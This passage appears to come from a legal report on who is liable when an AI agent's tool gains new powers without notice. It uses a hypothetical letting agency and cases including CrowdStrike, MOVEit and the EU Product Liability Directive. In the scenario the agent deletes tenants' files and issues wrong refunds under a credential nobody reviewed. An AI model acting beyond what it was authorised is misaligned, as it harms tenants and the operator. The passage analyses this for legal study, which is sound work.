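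The letting agency would struggle to make the same negligence claim. Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. The letting agency's provider could have tested its update on a thousand computers and seen it delete files and issue refunds exactly as designed. The agency's claim would have to concern the provider's decision to release the new actions without warning customers or asking for their approval.

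The trespass claim is a closer comparison because it depends on permission, not on the quality of the software. ch-aviation reports that the court found Delta had sufficiently pleaded unauthorised access, especially through its allegation that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates. Tool providers often reserve a general right to update their products. CrowdStrike relied on such a right, but at this early stage that did not end the case. However, the letting agency's provider changed software on its own servers or in a package that the agency's machine fetched, so the agency would first have to show that this counted as access to its computers.

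The surviving fraud claim suggests another argument. If a provider has promised customers that its tool will only read data, an update that lets it issue refunds may break that promise, even if the contract permits updates in general. The letting agency should therefore keep the provider's advertising and product documentation from the day of approval, along with the tool definitions.

Even if Delta wins, it may recover little of its loss. CrowdStrike's lawyer told reporters that the judge would either reject the case or limit damages to the "single-digit millions of dollars". An award below $10 million would cover less than 2 per cent of the $500 million that Delta claims. AirlineGeeks reports that CrowdStrike bases this argument on its contract with Delta and on Georgia law.

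Passengers have had less success than Delta. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed airline passengers' class action against it in June 2025. The court held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims relating to airline services. That obstacle is specific to air travel and would not affect the agency's tenants, but the dismissal shows that a software provider's customer may have a claim when people further along the chain do not.

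Companies may have shifted some of the loss among themselves without a court judgment. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for the same outage, and Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer refused to pay because third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The insurer's claim about compensation is its position in a lawsuit and has not been established as fact.

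Delta's US regulator also investigated the disruption at the airline and later closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. An operator can face official questions about a failure that began with its supplier, even while suing that supplier.

### MOVEit: suing the whole chain

Delta is a large company that has a direct contract with CrowdStrike. The letting agency's 40 tenants are more like the claimants in the MOVEit litigation, who had no dealings with the software's maker, Progress Software. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and obtained personal data belonging to the customers, patients and students of organisations that used it or whose suppliers did.

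Those people sued Progress, the firms that used MOVEit and some of those firms' clients. A federal court in Massachusetts is handling the cases together. In December 2024, Progress and more than 100 businesses, healthcare providers and government agencies failed to have the action dismissed, according to *IN RE*, Law360's running list of developments in the litigation.

The court then examined the claims more closely through *bellwether* defendants, a small number of parties whose cases serve as tests for the rest. On 31 July 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs rejected some of the claims against 15 of them but allowed others to continue. According to Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), a summary by a law firm for the claimants, the following survived against every group of bellwether defendants:

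| Surviving claim | What the claimants must broadly show |
|---|---|
| Negligence | the defendant failed to take reasonable care and this caused them harm |
| Massachusetts chapter 93A | the defendant engaged in unfair or deceptive business conduct |
| California Unfair Competition Law | the defendant's business practice was unfair |
| Third-party beneficiary | other parties made a contract for the claimants' benefit, and the defendant broke it |
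| Injunctive relief | the court should order the defendant to change its conduct |

Various other statutory claims also survived. As in Delta's case, the judge was ruling on allegations and had not yet weighed the evidence.

The third-party beneficiary claim could matter to the tenants, who have no contract with the tool provider. The letting agency does have one, and it may contain promises about protecting tenants' documents. If the two companies made those promises for the tenants' benefit, the tenants may be able to enforce them, depending on the contract's wording and the law that governs it.

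Several firms have settled instead of waiting for a trial:

- National Student Clearinghouse, which handles student data, agreed to pay 9.95 million dollars. Law360 records that the court gave final approval in May 2025.
- Nuance Communications, a Microsoft company that provides clinical documentation services, agreed to pay 8.5 million dollars. Law360's *Microsoft Unit Agrees to Pay $8.5M In MOVEIt Hack MDL* (2025) gives the size of the group as about 1.225 million patients.
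- Union Bank & Trust, a bank in Nebraska, proposed to pay 2.4 million dollars, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nebraska Bank to Pay $2.4 Million to Settle MOVEit Breach Suit* (2026). Customers could claim up to 10,000 dollars for extraordinary losses and 2,500 for ordinary ones, or take 100 dollars in cash.

Nuance's settlement comes to about 7 dollars a patient before deductions. The letting agency's tenants would have a different kind of claim, since restoring their deleted files cost an average of 1,500 euros each. Their claim would be easier to prove because a specific bill is clearer evidence of harm than the theft of someone's data.

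All three firms were connected to the data that the attackers took, but none of them wrote MOVEit. Nuance paid patients of the healthcare providers that used its services. In the letting agency's case, the landlords who hired the agency would be in a similar position to those providers, and tenants might sue the landlords too.

The MOVEit attackers broke in through a weakness that already existed, while the letting agency's agent used an action that the provider had deliberately added. The rulings therefore do not establish that a company is negligent if it accepts an update without inspecting it. The course of the litigation is still relevant, because claimants did not have to choose one company at the start, and companies that used the tool could not escape every claim merely because another company had made it.

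MOVEit also points to a risk in being cautious. An operator that holds every update for inspection will also delay fixes for security flaws. A court judging the letting agency's conduct would have to consider both risks, since an agency that never updated its tools might also be careless.

### The ChatGPT apps: an announced expansion

In all the harmful cases above, the people affected learned of the problem only after it had begun. OpenAI's 2026 update to the ChatGPT apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox was different. The apps connect ChatGPT to a customer's account with each service. Box and Dropbox store files, Notion holds notes and documents, and Linear tracks software projects.

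OpenAI told customers in a community forum post, *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps*, that the new versions added actions, including writing data where the app supported it. This is the same type of change as in the letting agency's case. OpenAI asked workspace administrators to review the apps' scopes and reauthorise them where necessary.

OpenAI listed the scopes for each app:

| App | Scopes listed by OpenAI | May need reconnecting |
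|---|---|---|
| Box | read and write for files, AI functions and document generation | yes |
| Linear | read and write | yes |
| Dropbox | read and write file contents, change sharing, read file details, account information, email and identity | not mentioned |
| Notion | none | yes |

The list is much more informative than MCP's automatic signal. An administrator could see, for example, that Dropbox's scopes now covered changing how files are shared. But OpenAI did not mark which scopes were new, so an administrator needed a record of the old ones to spot the additions. The list gives no scopes for Notion, so an administrator would have to compare its actions directly.

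The post also came too late to serve as advance warning, because OpenAI published it the day after the rollout. A forum post might not reach every administrator, although OpenAI may have used other channels too.

OpenAI said that customers with existing connections to Box, Notion and Linear might need to reconnect them before using the updated apps. Where reconnection was required, the agent could not use the new actions until someone reconnected the app. This protects an operator even if it reads the notice late. OpenAI did not mention reconnection for Dropbox. If an existing Dropbox connection already had write permission, the new actions might have become available immediately, but the post is not detailed enough to tell.

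The update also shows that the company giving notice does not have to be the one that wrote the tool. OpenAI does not state whether it or the four services wrote the new actions, but it controlled where customers managed the apps, so it was in a good position to tell them about the changes. An administrator who received only a separate message from each service might not have known how the changes affected ChatGPT.

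OpenAI reported no harm from the update, and the advice in its post covers only connection problems. The letting agency would have learned from a similar message that its document tool could now issue refunds. The agency could then have removed that permission before the agent used it, if the message had arrived within nine days and somebody had read it.

### Limits of the comparison

| Case | Who made the change | Notice before it took effect | Who bore the loss | Legal result |
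|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | the developer of an unofficial copy | none | users and people named in their emails | no known suit or charge |
| Postman's MCP server | probably an outside attacker | none known | unknown | unknown |
| CrowdStrike | the provider, by mistake | none, according to Delta | customers and passengers | Delta's main claims may proceed; passengers' suit dismissed |
| MOVEit | nobody; attackers used an existing flaw | not applicable | people whose data the attackers took | some claims proceed; several firms have settled |
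| ChatGPT apps | OpenAI or the four services | none in the forum post, which came a day later | no reported loss | none reported |

The letting agency's case combines an honest provider, an update that worked as intended, a lack of notice and a resulting loss, and none of these earlier cases has all four. A court would have to draw on CrowdStrike for the question of permission and on MOVEit for the claims of people outside the contract, but neither is a direct precedent.

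This gap does not mean that such losses are rare. The earlier cases became known because millions of computers crashed, criminals stole data on a large scale, or a security company had reason to publicise what it found. A wrong refund is easier to miss. The operator may blame the language model, repay the money and never compare the old tool list with the new one. Even if it identifies the update, it may settle privately with the provider to avoid a public dispute about its own controls.

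The lawsuits offer limited guidance on fault. In the rulings in Delta's favour and in the MOVEit litigation, the courts let claims proceed without deciding who was to blame. A firm may also settle to avoid the expense of a trial. The rulings are all American, so they do not bind a European court hearing the letting agency's case. Each party's legal position has to be worked out from the general liability rules, beginning with those for the tool provider.

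## Deciding whether the tool provider is liable

A claimant can sue a tool provider for negligence, breach of contract or supplying a defective product. Product liability is the sensible place to start, because the claimant doesn't need a contract with the provider or proof of negligence. It matters most to the letting agency's 40 tenants, because they never dealt with the provider.

In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, governs the tool provider's liability. A claim under it succeeds only if the tool is a product, it was defective at the relevant time, the defendant counts as its maker, and the Directive covers the loss.

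### When the new EU rules apply

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start date a day later, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

Each member state has to pass its own law to give the Directive effect. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. In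 *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally has to sue under existing national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Courts there must still interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

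### Whether a tool is a product

Software is a product under the Directive whether the customer installs it, reaches it over a network or subscribes to it as a service. The letting agency's tool is therefore a product in either packaged or hosted form. A free tool also qualifies if its provider supplies it in the course of business.

Under the Directive, information is not a product, and information includes the content of digital files and bare source code. A provider that changed only the text of a tool's description might rely on this exclusion. The claimant could reply that the description is a working part of the software, because the language model uses it to choose an action. The Directive does not settle the point. The exclusion would not help the letting agency's provider, whose update added two working actions.

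The Directive also excludes services as such, except for a *related service*, which is a digital service connected to a product that could not perform one of its functions without it. The traffic data in a navigation system is an example. The exception matters when a tool depends on another company's service and that service changes. If the tool provider agreed to the connection, the service counts as a component within the provider's control, and the provider is liable for any defect the service causes in the tool.

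### What makes a tool defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the general public may expect, given the users the product is meant for. Because the test is safety rather than fitness for use, a document tool that often fails to open documents may be a poor product without being defective. A tool can also be unsafe even if it does everything its maker intended.

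The European Parliament and Council list circumstances that a court must consider. Several of them bear on silent expansion:

- how the provider presented the tool, including its labelling and instructions
- how people will foreseeably use it, including misuse that is not unreasonable
- how its safety is affected by any ability to acquire new features after release
- how other products that people can be expected to use with it will affect it

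The letting agency's provider presented its tool as a way to read documents and a deposit account. It then added features, including a refund action, to the tool its customers were already using, and it knew that they connected the tool to AI agents. An agent could therefore call the refund action on its next task.

A warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Under the Directive's preamble, a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A provider that emails its customers about a dangerous new action but switches it on anyway may therefore still be liable in the EU, though the email would affect what customers could reasonably expect.

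A version of a tool is not defective just because a better one replaced it. If the provider responded to the loss by requiring a separate permission for refunds, the tenants could not rely on that change alone to prove that the earlier version was defective.

### Updates and continuing control

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. Without an exception, the letting agency's provider could easily use this defence, because the tool was read-only when the agency first connected it.

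The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, including an update, that is within the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control if it supplies the update, agrees to someone else supplying it, or is still able to supply updates. The reasoning is that manufacturers used to lose control of a product when they released it, but they often keep control of software after release.

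A hosted tool stays within its provider's control because the provider runs it. The provider of an installed package also keeps control as long as it can publish new versions. If the agency rewrote the package's code, that change would be outside the provider's control unless the provider had agreed to it.

Some updates go further and count as a *substantial modification*, which makes the result legally a new product. Where product-safety law sets its own threshold, that threshold applies. Otherwise the change must meet both of these conditions:

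1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

An update that turns a reading tool into one that deletes files and issues refunds probably meets both conditions for a substantial modification. The provider's original risk assessment is important for the first condition. If the provider already anticipated a later version with refunds in that assessment, the update may not be a substantial modification, although the provider would then have to explain why it identified the danger and told nobody.

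A claimant normally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period. It can also bring an old tool under the new law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) states that any substantial modification "or update" after the law's start date may do this. The Directive's wording supports that claim for substantial modifications, but its support for minor updates is weaker because the preamble treats only a substantially modified product as new. A provider that adds "delete files" to a tool from 2025 should assume that the new rules apply from the day of the update.

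### Who counts as the maker

The manufacturer is whoever develops the product, has it made, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. A company that sells another firm's tool under its own brand is therefore liable as if it had written the tool. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reads the Directive the same way for companies that sell whole agents under their own brand.

A tool may also be a component of a larger product. If a software company sells a finished agent with the document tool built in, the tenants can claim against both that company and the tool's maker. If the letting agency connected the tool, the agent's maker may not have consented to the connection, because making a connection possible or recommending a brand is not enough to count as consent. The tenants could then claim against the tool's maker because the tool is a product in its own right.

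A component maker has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A tool provider could use this defence if the agent's seller had asked it to turn on refunds for every existing customer, but the defence would be harder to use if the provider had made that choice alone.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, claimants can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A tool that a European customer reaches over the internet may have neither. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only in narrower circumstances.

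### Proving the claim

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be difficult for a tenant who has never seen the agency's software, so the Directive eases the task in several ways.

Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. This is particularly useful for hosted tools, where the provider may have the only complete copy of the old version. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the tool was defective.

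The court must also presume a defect if the tool did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, such as a duty under another law to announce dangerous changes. An obvious malfunction also triggers the presumption, but that would not apply here because the refund and delete actions worked correctly.

The court also presumes causation if the tool was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. A tenant would not have to explain why the language model deleted a file. The provider can rebut each of these presumptions.

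National laws may differ slightly. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption easier to obtain. The Directive does not expressly allow such variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

A provider may also argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the provider knew. This defence is weak when the provider deliberately wrote the new action. Finland plans to keep excluding the defence.

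### Which losses the Directive covers

The Directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, not companies. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes. It covers financial loss only when the loss results from one of these kinds of damage.

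| Loss | Covered by the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' files, 60,000 euros to restore | possibly | destroyed data count, unless used for professional purposes |
| Refunds to the wrong accounts, 300,000 euros | no | financial loss with no damage to a person, property or data |
| Emails copied by postmark-mcp | no | a leak does not destroy or corrupt data |

It is unclear whether the provider is liable for the tenants' files. The preamble covers deleted digital files, including the cost of restoring them, but it excludes data used professionally, "even if not exclusively so", and the agency held these files for its business. The provider could argue that a payslip the agency reads to vet a tenant is professional data. The tenants could answer that the payslip is private to them and that the exclusion concerns the injured person's own use.

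The Directive does not specify whose use counts. The tenants' reading better fits its aim of protecting private individuals, because most people keep private files with a company. Their case is strongest for files that the agency only stored and weakest for files it needed for its own decisions. A self-employed tenant would probably recover nothing for business accounts.

Whether a tenant can claim also depends on who paid for the restoration. A tenant who gets the files back at no cost, for example from a backup, has no material loss to claim. If the agency paid the 60,000 euros, it cannot claim the money as its own loss, because it is a company. It may be able to take over the tenants' claims, since the Directive lets those who acquire an injured person's right by law or contract sue on it. The agency should get legal advice before it reimburses anyone.

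The 300,000 euros are outside the Directive even if some of the money was tenants' deposits. A tenant whose deposit is gone has lost money, but nothing the tenant owns has been damaged. The tenant would normally demand the deposit from whoever was obliged to return it. The Directive therefore covers at most 60,000 of the 360,000 euros lost in the letting agency case.

For the rest, the agency has to rely on its contract with the provider or on national negligence law, which the Directive leaves in place. The contract may limit what the agency can recover, but not what the provider owes the tenants under the Directive. EU legislators may return to the subject. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that they were divided in October over bringing back separate AI liability rules.

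### The American dispute over software

The United States has no single product liability statute. State courts develop most of the law, and many draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement has no force until a court adopts it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt it in a case about a house fire, but drew on some of its principles (the opinion is on the Pennsylvania courts website).

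UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that product liability traditionally concerns tangible goods and that the Restatement excludes services, even commercial ones. A provider of a hosted tool would argue that it sells a service. Sanchez (2026) finds in *Are Apps Products?* that trial courts, without guidance from higher courts, have disagreed on whether apps are products.

Two recent lines of cases favour claimants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued the maker of a chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that the app's design was defective. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the court's reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The court treated the app as a product for claims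 about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

The other approach comes from the federal litigation over social media and young users, which had more than 2,200 active cases in February 2026. The court examined individual functions of each app instead of classifying the app as a whole. A McGuireWoods legal alert describes this as a test of functionality rather than tangibility.

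Both approaches would help someone suing over the letting agency's tool, because "delete files" is a separate function that acts on stored data and expresses no ideas. The provider's best counter-argument is that both courts dealt with apps for the general public, while its customers are businesses that buy a service under a negotiated contract.

Other courts have been less willing to apply product liability. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the claimants won on negligence alone because the court would not extend product liability to the platforms. A tool provider could likewise defeat the product liability claim and still lose the case if the claimant proves that a careful company would not have released the update in that way. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in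 Congress, would classify AI systems as products.

### Design, warnings and the time after sale

Under Section 1 of the Restatement, a commercial seller or distributor of a defective product is liable for "harm to persons or property", as quoted in an NYU Law course outline. The defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution, and may be in the manufacture of a particular item, the design or the warnings. An update that silently expands an agent's reach raises questions about design and warnings, since every customer receives the software as the provider intended it.

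To prove a *design defect*, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a teaching text, contrasts this with the older consumer expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Some states still use the older test, which is closer to the European test.

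The letting agency's claim would meet the first requirement fairly easily, because the provider could have put "issue refund" under a new scope. Customers who wanted refunds would have had to approve that scope once, and the rest would have kept the tool they had.

A product has a *warning defect* when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence made the product not reasonably safe. According to an article on the legal review site Jotwell, this standard has troubled courts and commentators, and critics want to require claimants to identify a reasonable alternative warning. The letting agency could meet that requirement with one sentence: "From 1 March this tool can delete files and issue refunds under your existing credential."

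The agency would also have to show that the warning would have made a difference. The provider would argue that since nobody at the agency had reviewed the agency's overly broad credential, nobody would have read a warning email either. The agency would have a stronger answer if it had a named person who handled such messages and records of acting on earlier ones.

Section 10 of the Restatement adds a *duty to warn after sale*. A seller can be liable for failing to send a later warning if a reasonable person in its position would have sent one. This depends on four conditions, which apply to the letting agency's provider as follows:

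| Condition | Hosted tool with customer accounts | Package downloaded anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | yes, if it knows that agents use the tool | the same |
| It can identify the people to warn and assume they are unaware | yes | often not |
| It can reach them, and they can act on the warning | yes, by email or in the account portal | only through release notes or the package itself |
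| The risk justifies the burden of warning | probably, for deletions and payments | depends on the cost of reaching users |

The drafters of section 10 were thinking mainly of sellers who discover a danger in goods they have already sold. A provider that replaces a hosted tool creates the danger itself, and it delivers the new version when the customer next calls the tool. A claimant could therefore argue that the update was a new distribution, so the ordinary duty to warn applied then and the claim does not need section 10. States also differ over whether they recognise a duty to warn after sale.

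### The economic loss rule

Under the *economic loss rule*, American courts generally do not let someone who has lost only money recover it through a negligence or product liability claim. The rule leaves commercial losses to contracts, where the parties can agree on a price for the risk. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to faulty ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, so the ships' charterers could seek recovery only under contract law.

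Under the rule, the letting agency probably could not recover the 300,000 euros through a product claim, since no person or property was harmed. It would have to claim under its contract with the provider, which may promise that the tool was read-only and may cap damages.

Exceptions vary by state and often cover fraud or a duty independent of the contract. Delta's negligence and trespass claims against CrowdStrike have survived so far, although the airline had a contract and its loss was largely financial.

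The tenants may recover the cost of restoring their files if lost data count as damaged property. Otherwise, the economic loss rule may exclude that cost too. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data count, whereas the EU Directive expressly includes destroyed data. A tenant with the same loss could therefore have a better claim in Germany than in some American states.

### An update that works as designed

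None of the American rulings described above concerns an update that worked as its maker intended. The letting agency's provider would argue that a refund function that issues refunds cannot be defective. Businesses need such functions, and customers expect software to gain features over time. On this view, the model chose the wrong accounts and the provider only carried out a valid instruction.

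The argument is sound about the refund function itself, but it leaves out how the provider introduced it. A claimant can accept that refunds are useful and still object that the provider activated them under an old permission, for customers who had chosen a read-only tool. The automatic activation is the unsafe feature, and it was a design decision like any other.

This claim is possible under both legal systems. Under the European test, a court can ask whether people are entitled to expect that a read-only tool won't start making payments without anyone's approval. Under the American test, it can compare the update with a version that kept new actions off until the customer enabled them. The reconnection step in OpenAI's 2026 update to its ChatGPT apps shows that this alternative is practical.

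The claim weakens as the change becomes smaller or more predictable. Customers would not be very surprised if an accounting tool that already issues refunds began issuing them in a second currency, or if a general-purpose tool gained new actions after its provider had advertised from the start that it would keep adding them. Such advertising lowers what customers may expect, although in Europe it cannot make an unsafe product safe.

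The letting agency has a stronger claim over the tool's design than over the missing warning. The warning claim depends on whether a busy employee would have read an email within nine days. A new scope would have blocked the refunds even if nobody had read an email, unless the client obtained the wider credential without asking a person.

### The provider's best reply

The provider's strongest defense is that it cannot know what each agent is allowed to do. It may have thousands of customers. Some want their agents to issue refunds and others would strongly object, and only the customer knows what it has approved internally. The letting agency also issued a credential that allowed deletions and payments, which looked like permission to the provider.

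American law gives this reply some support. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the seller of a component that is not itself defective is liable for the finished product only if the seller substantially participated in integrating the component. A provider that publishes a general-purpose tool and plays no part in how customers connect it can argue that the customer is responsible for an unsafe combination.

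The reply does not fit the letting agency's case well. The provider needed to know only what its own tool could do before and after the update, not what the agency had approved, and it wrote both versions. The comparison of input lists that Ameur and colleagues propose requires only those two versions. If a tool uses MCP's authorization scheme, its host can also see which scopes each credential carries. Before releasing the update, the host could have counted how many existing customers would receive the refund action automatically.

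The broad credential technically allows refunds, but it is limited evidence that the agency permitted them. An agency that connects a tool with no refund action has had no reason to decide whether its agent may issue refunds. If the provider's published list of scopes led the client to request too much, the provider helped create the permission it now relies on. In the EU, the agency's carelessness would not reduce the tenants' claim against the provider, but it would affect how the two companies divide the loss.

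A tool provider has a much stronger defense when it could not have known how its tool would be used. The author of an installed package usually sees neither the customers' names nor their credentials, and a provider cannot foresee every combination of its tool with other companies' tools. Suppose a provider updates its calendar tool in good faith to accept longer search texts, and an agent then pastes confidential emails into them. If the provider did not know that the agent could read mail and had no reason to expect this use, a court should be slow to hold it liable.

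### Unpaid open-source authors

Many MCP servers are open-source software. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a document tool in an open repository and later adds a "delete files" function is therefore not liable under the Directive, even to tenants who lose private data.

The exclusion depends on whether the software is supplied commercially, so being free and open-source is not enough to qualify. A payment company that publishes a free open-source server so that more customers will use its paid service is probably acting commercially. The rules also cover an author who charges for the software, or who takes users' personal data in return and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Non-profit organisations are normally outside the rules. Sponsorship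 and paid support may lead to disputes, because an author can start as a volunteer and gradually build a business.

If a company builds the volunteer's tool into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the tool's defects. This gives the company a reason to inspect each new version. But if the letting agency installed the free package itself, there may be no commercial supplier of the tool for the tenants to sue under the Directive. In that case, they would have to seek compensation from the agency or under national negligence law.

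American law reaches a similar result for a different reason. Section 1 of the Restatement applies to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", which a hobbyist usually isn't. A negligence claim is still possible in principle. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, but a disclaimer between author and user does not necessarily bind a tenant who never accepted it. In practice, though, an unpaid author rarely has 360,000 euros or insurance to cover such a loss.

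It is reasonable to protect volunteers from liability because they earn nothing from the tool and could avoid the risk only by no longer publishing it. But this leaves the loss with people who had even less influence over the update. The protection is easier to justify when the operator that chose the free tool is held responsible for that choice.

### Hostile publishers

A publisher who deliberately adds harmful code, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, has no serious defence on the merits. Fraud, unauthorised access and intentional harm create liability under ordinary civil law and often lead to criminal charges, so the claimant does not need to argue about what users were entitled to expect.

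Product liability adds little in such a case. The Directive does not cover copied emails, though data protection law may provide compensation for them. If the attacker published the package free of charge under an open-source licence, he might also claim that he was not acting commercially, but that argument would not protect him from the other claims.

The main difficulty is collecting the money. Claimants cannot collect from a liable publisher who used a false name or lives where no court order can be enforced against him. The Directive allows member states to compensate victims when nobody can be held liable or the liable party is insolvent, but it does not require them to. Claimants will therefore look for a solvent company that chose, approved or distributed the tool.

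If an attacker takes over a provider's publishing account, as may have happened to Postman in 2025, the provider could argue that it never placed the hostile version on the market. The Directive exempts a manufacturer that proves this, and its preamble mentions someone else causing a product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will.

The claimant could respond that the provider's poor security made the tool defective before the attack. A cybersecurity weakness can be a defect, and a third party's exploitation of it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. It is unsettled whether weak protection of a publishing account is a defect in the product or only a failing in the company. If the account lacked basic protection, such as a second login step, a negligence claim would avoid that question because negligence concerns the company's conduct.

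## Deciding whether the company running the agent is liable

The letting agency's tenants are more likely to sue the agency than the tool provider. They know who the agency is, they gave it their documents and deposits, and it chose to use an AI agent. Courts have been unreceptive to the argument that an agent acted on its own, so the agency would do better to argue that it took reasonable care. Whether it did depends on how it set up the agent and what it did in the nine days after the update.

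### Whose act it was

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had booked a flight after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

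According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal then applied the usual test for negligent misrepresentation and found that Air Canada had been careless and that the passenger had lost money by relying on the chatbot. An operator that has to answer for its agent's act may therefore still win the case if it was careful.

A German court reached a similar view of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) reports that one summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. According to the headnotes to the Munich court's judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), the summaries are Google's own content and the company is directly liable for false statements in them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: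 the summaries use their own words, they made claims that appeared in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The last reason applies most easily to the tenants, who would have nobody to sue if the law attributed an agent's act to no one.

The Munich ruling is a limited precedent. It is an interim injunction, and German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction but usually does for damages. Google also ran the whole system itself, so the court did not have to choose between an operator and an outside supplier. Google announced it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

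Both cases concern statements, while the letting agency's agent moved money and deleted files. This difference probably doesn't help the agency, because the refunds left its account under a credential it had issued. That ties them to the agency at least as closely as a chatbot's answer is tied to an airline.

California has put part of this reasoning into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants that build, alter or use AI from escaping a claim by blaming the AI for the harm, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises it. The rule covers operators because they use the system. It removes only that defence, so an operator can still argue, for example, that it could not have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault.

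Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took the same view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". He also said it was too early for new laws and the FTC should enforce the ones it has.

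Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and it is unclear how far they apply to operators. In *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Hennis (2026) notes that Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers who instruct agents, but argues that the same logic applies to any company that gives an agent its tasks. Reuters' reading fits better with the FTC's investigation at the time, which concerned OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

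Ferguson's argument also does not fully cover the letting agency's case, because nobody told the agent to issue refunds. Brinsa addresses this by separating instructions from access, since even an agent doing something nobody asked for can only use the access somebody gave it.

### Liability without carelessness

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to software because American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, and an instrument cannot be negligent. Someone suing the company running the agent for negligence therefore has to find fault in what the company's own people did or failed to do.

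According to PYMNTS, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. The letting agency would find this hard to answer. It never decided to let the agent make refunds, but it issued a credential that allowed them.

Some claims do not depend on carelessness. If the agency owes a tenant a deposit, it still owes it after its AI agent pays the money to somebody else. The agency can ask the recipient to return the payment, but the tenant does not have to wait for that to happen. The agency also cannot rely on a clause in its contract with the tool provider, because the tenant never agreed to it.

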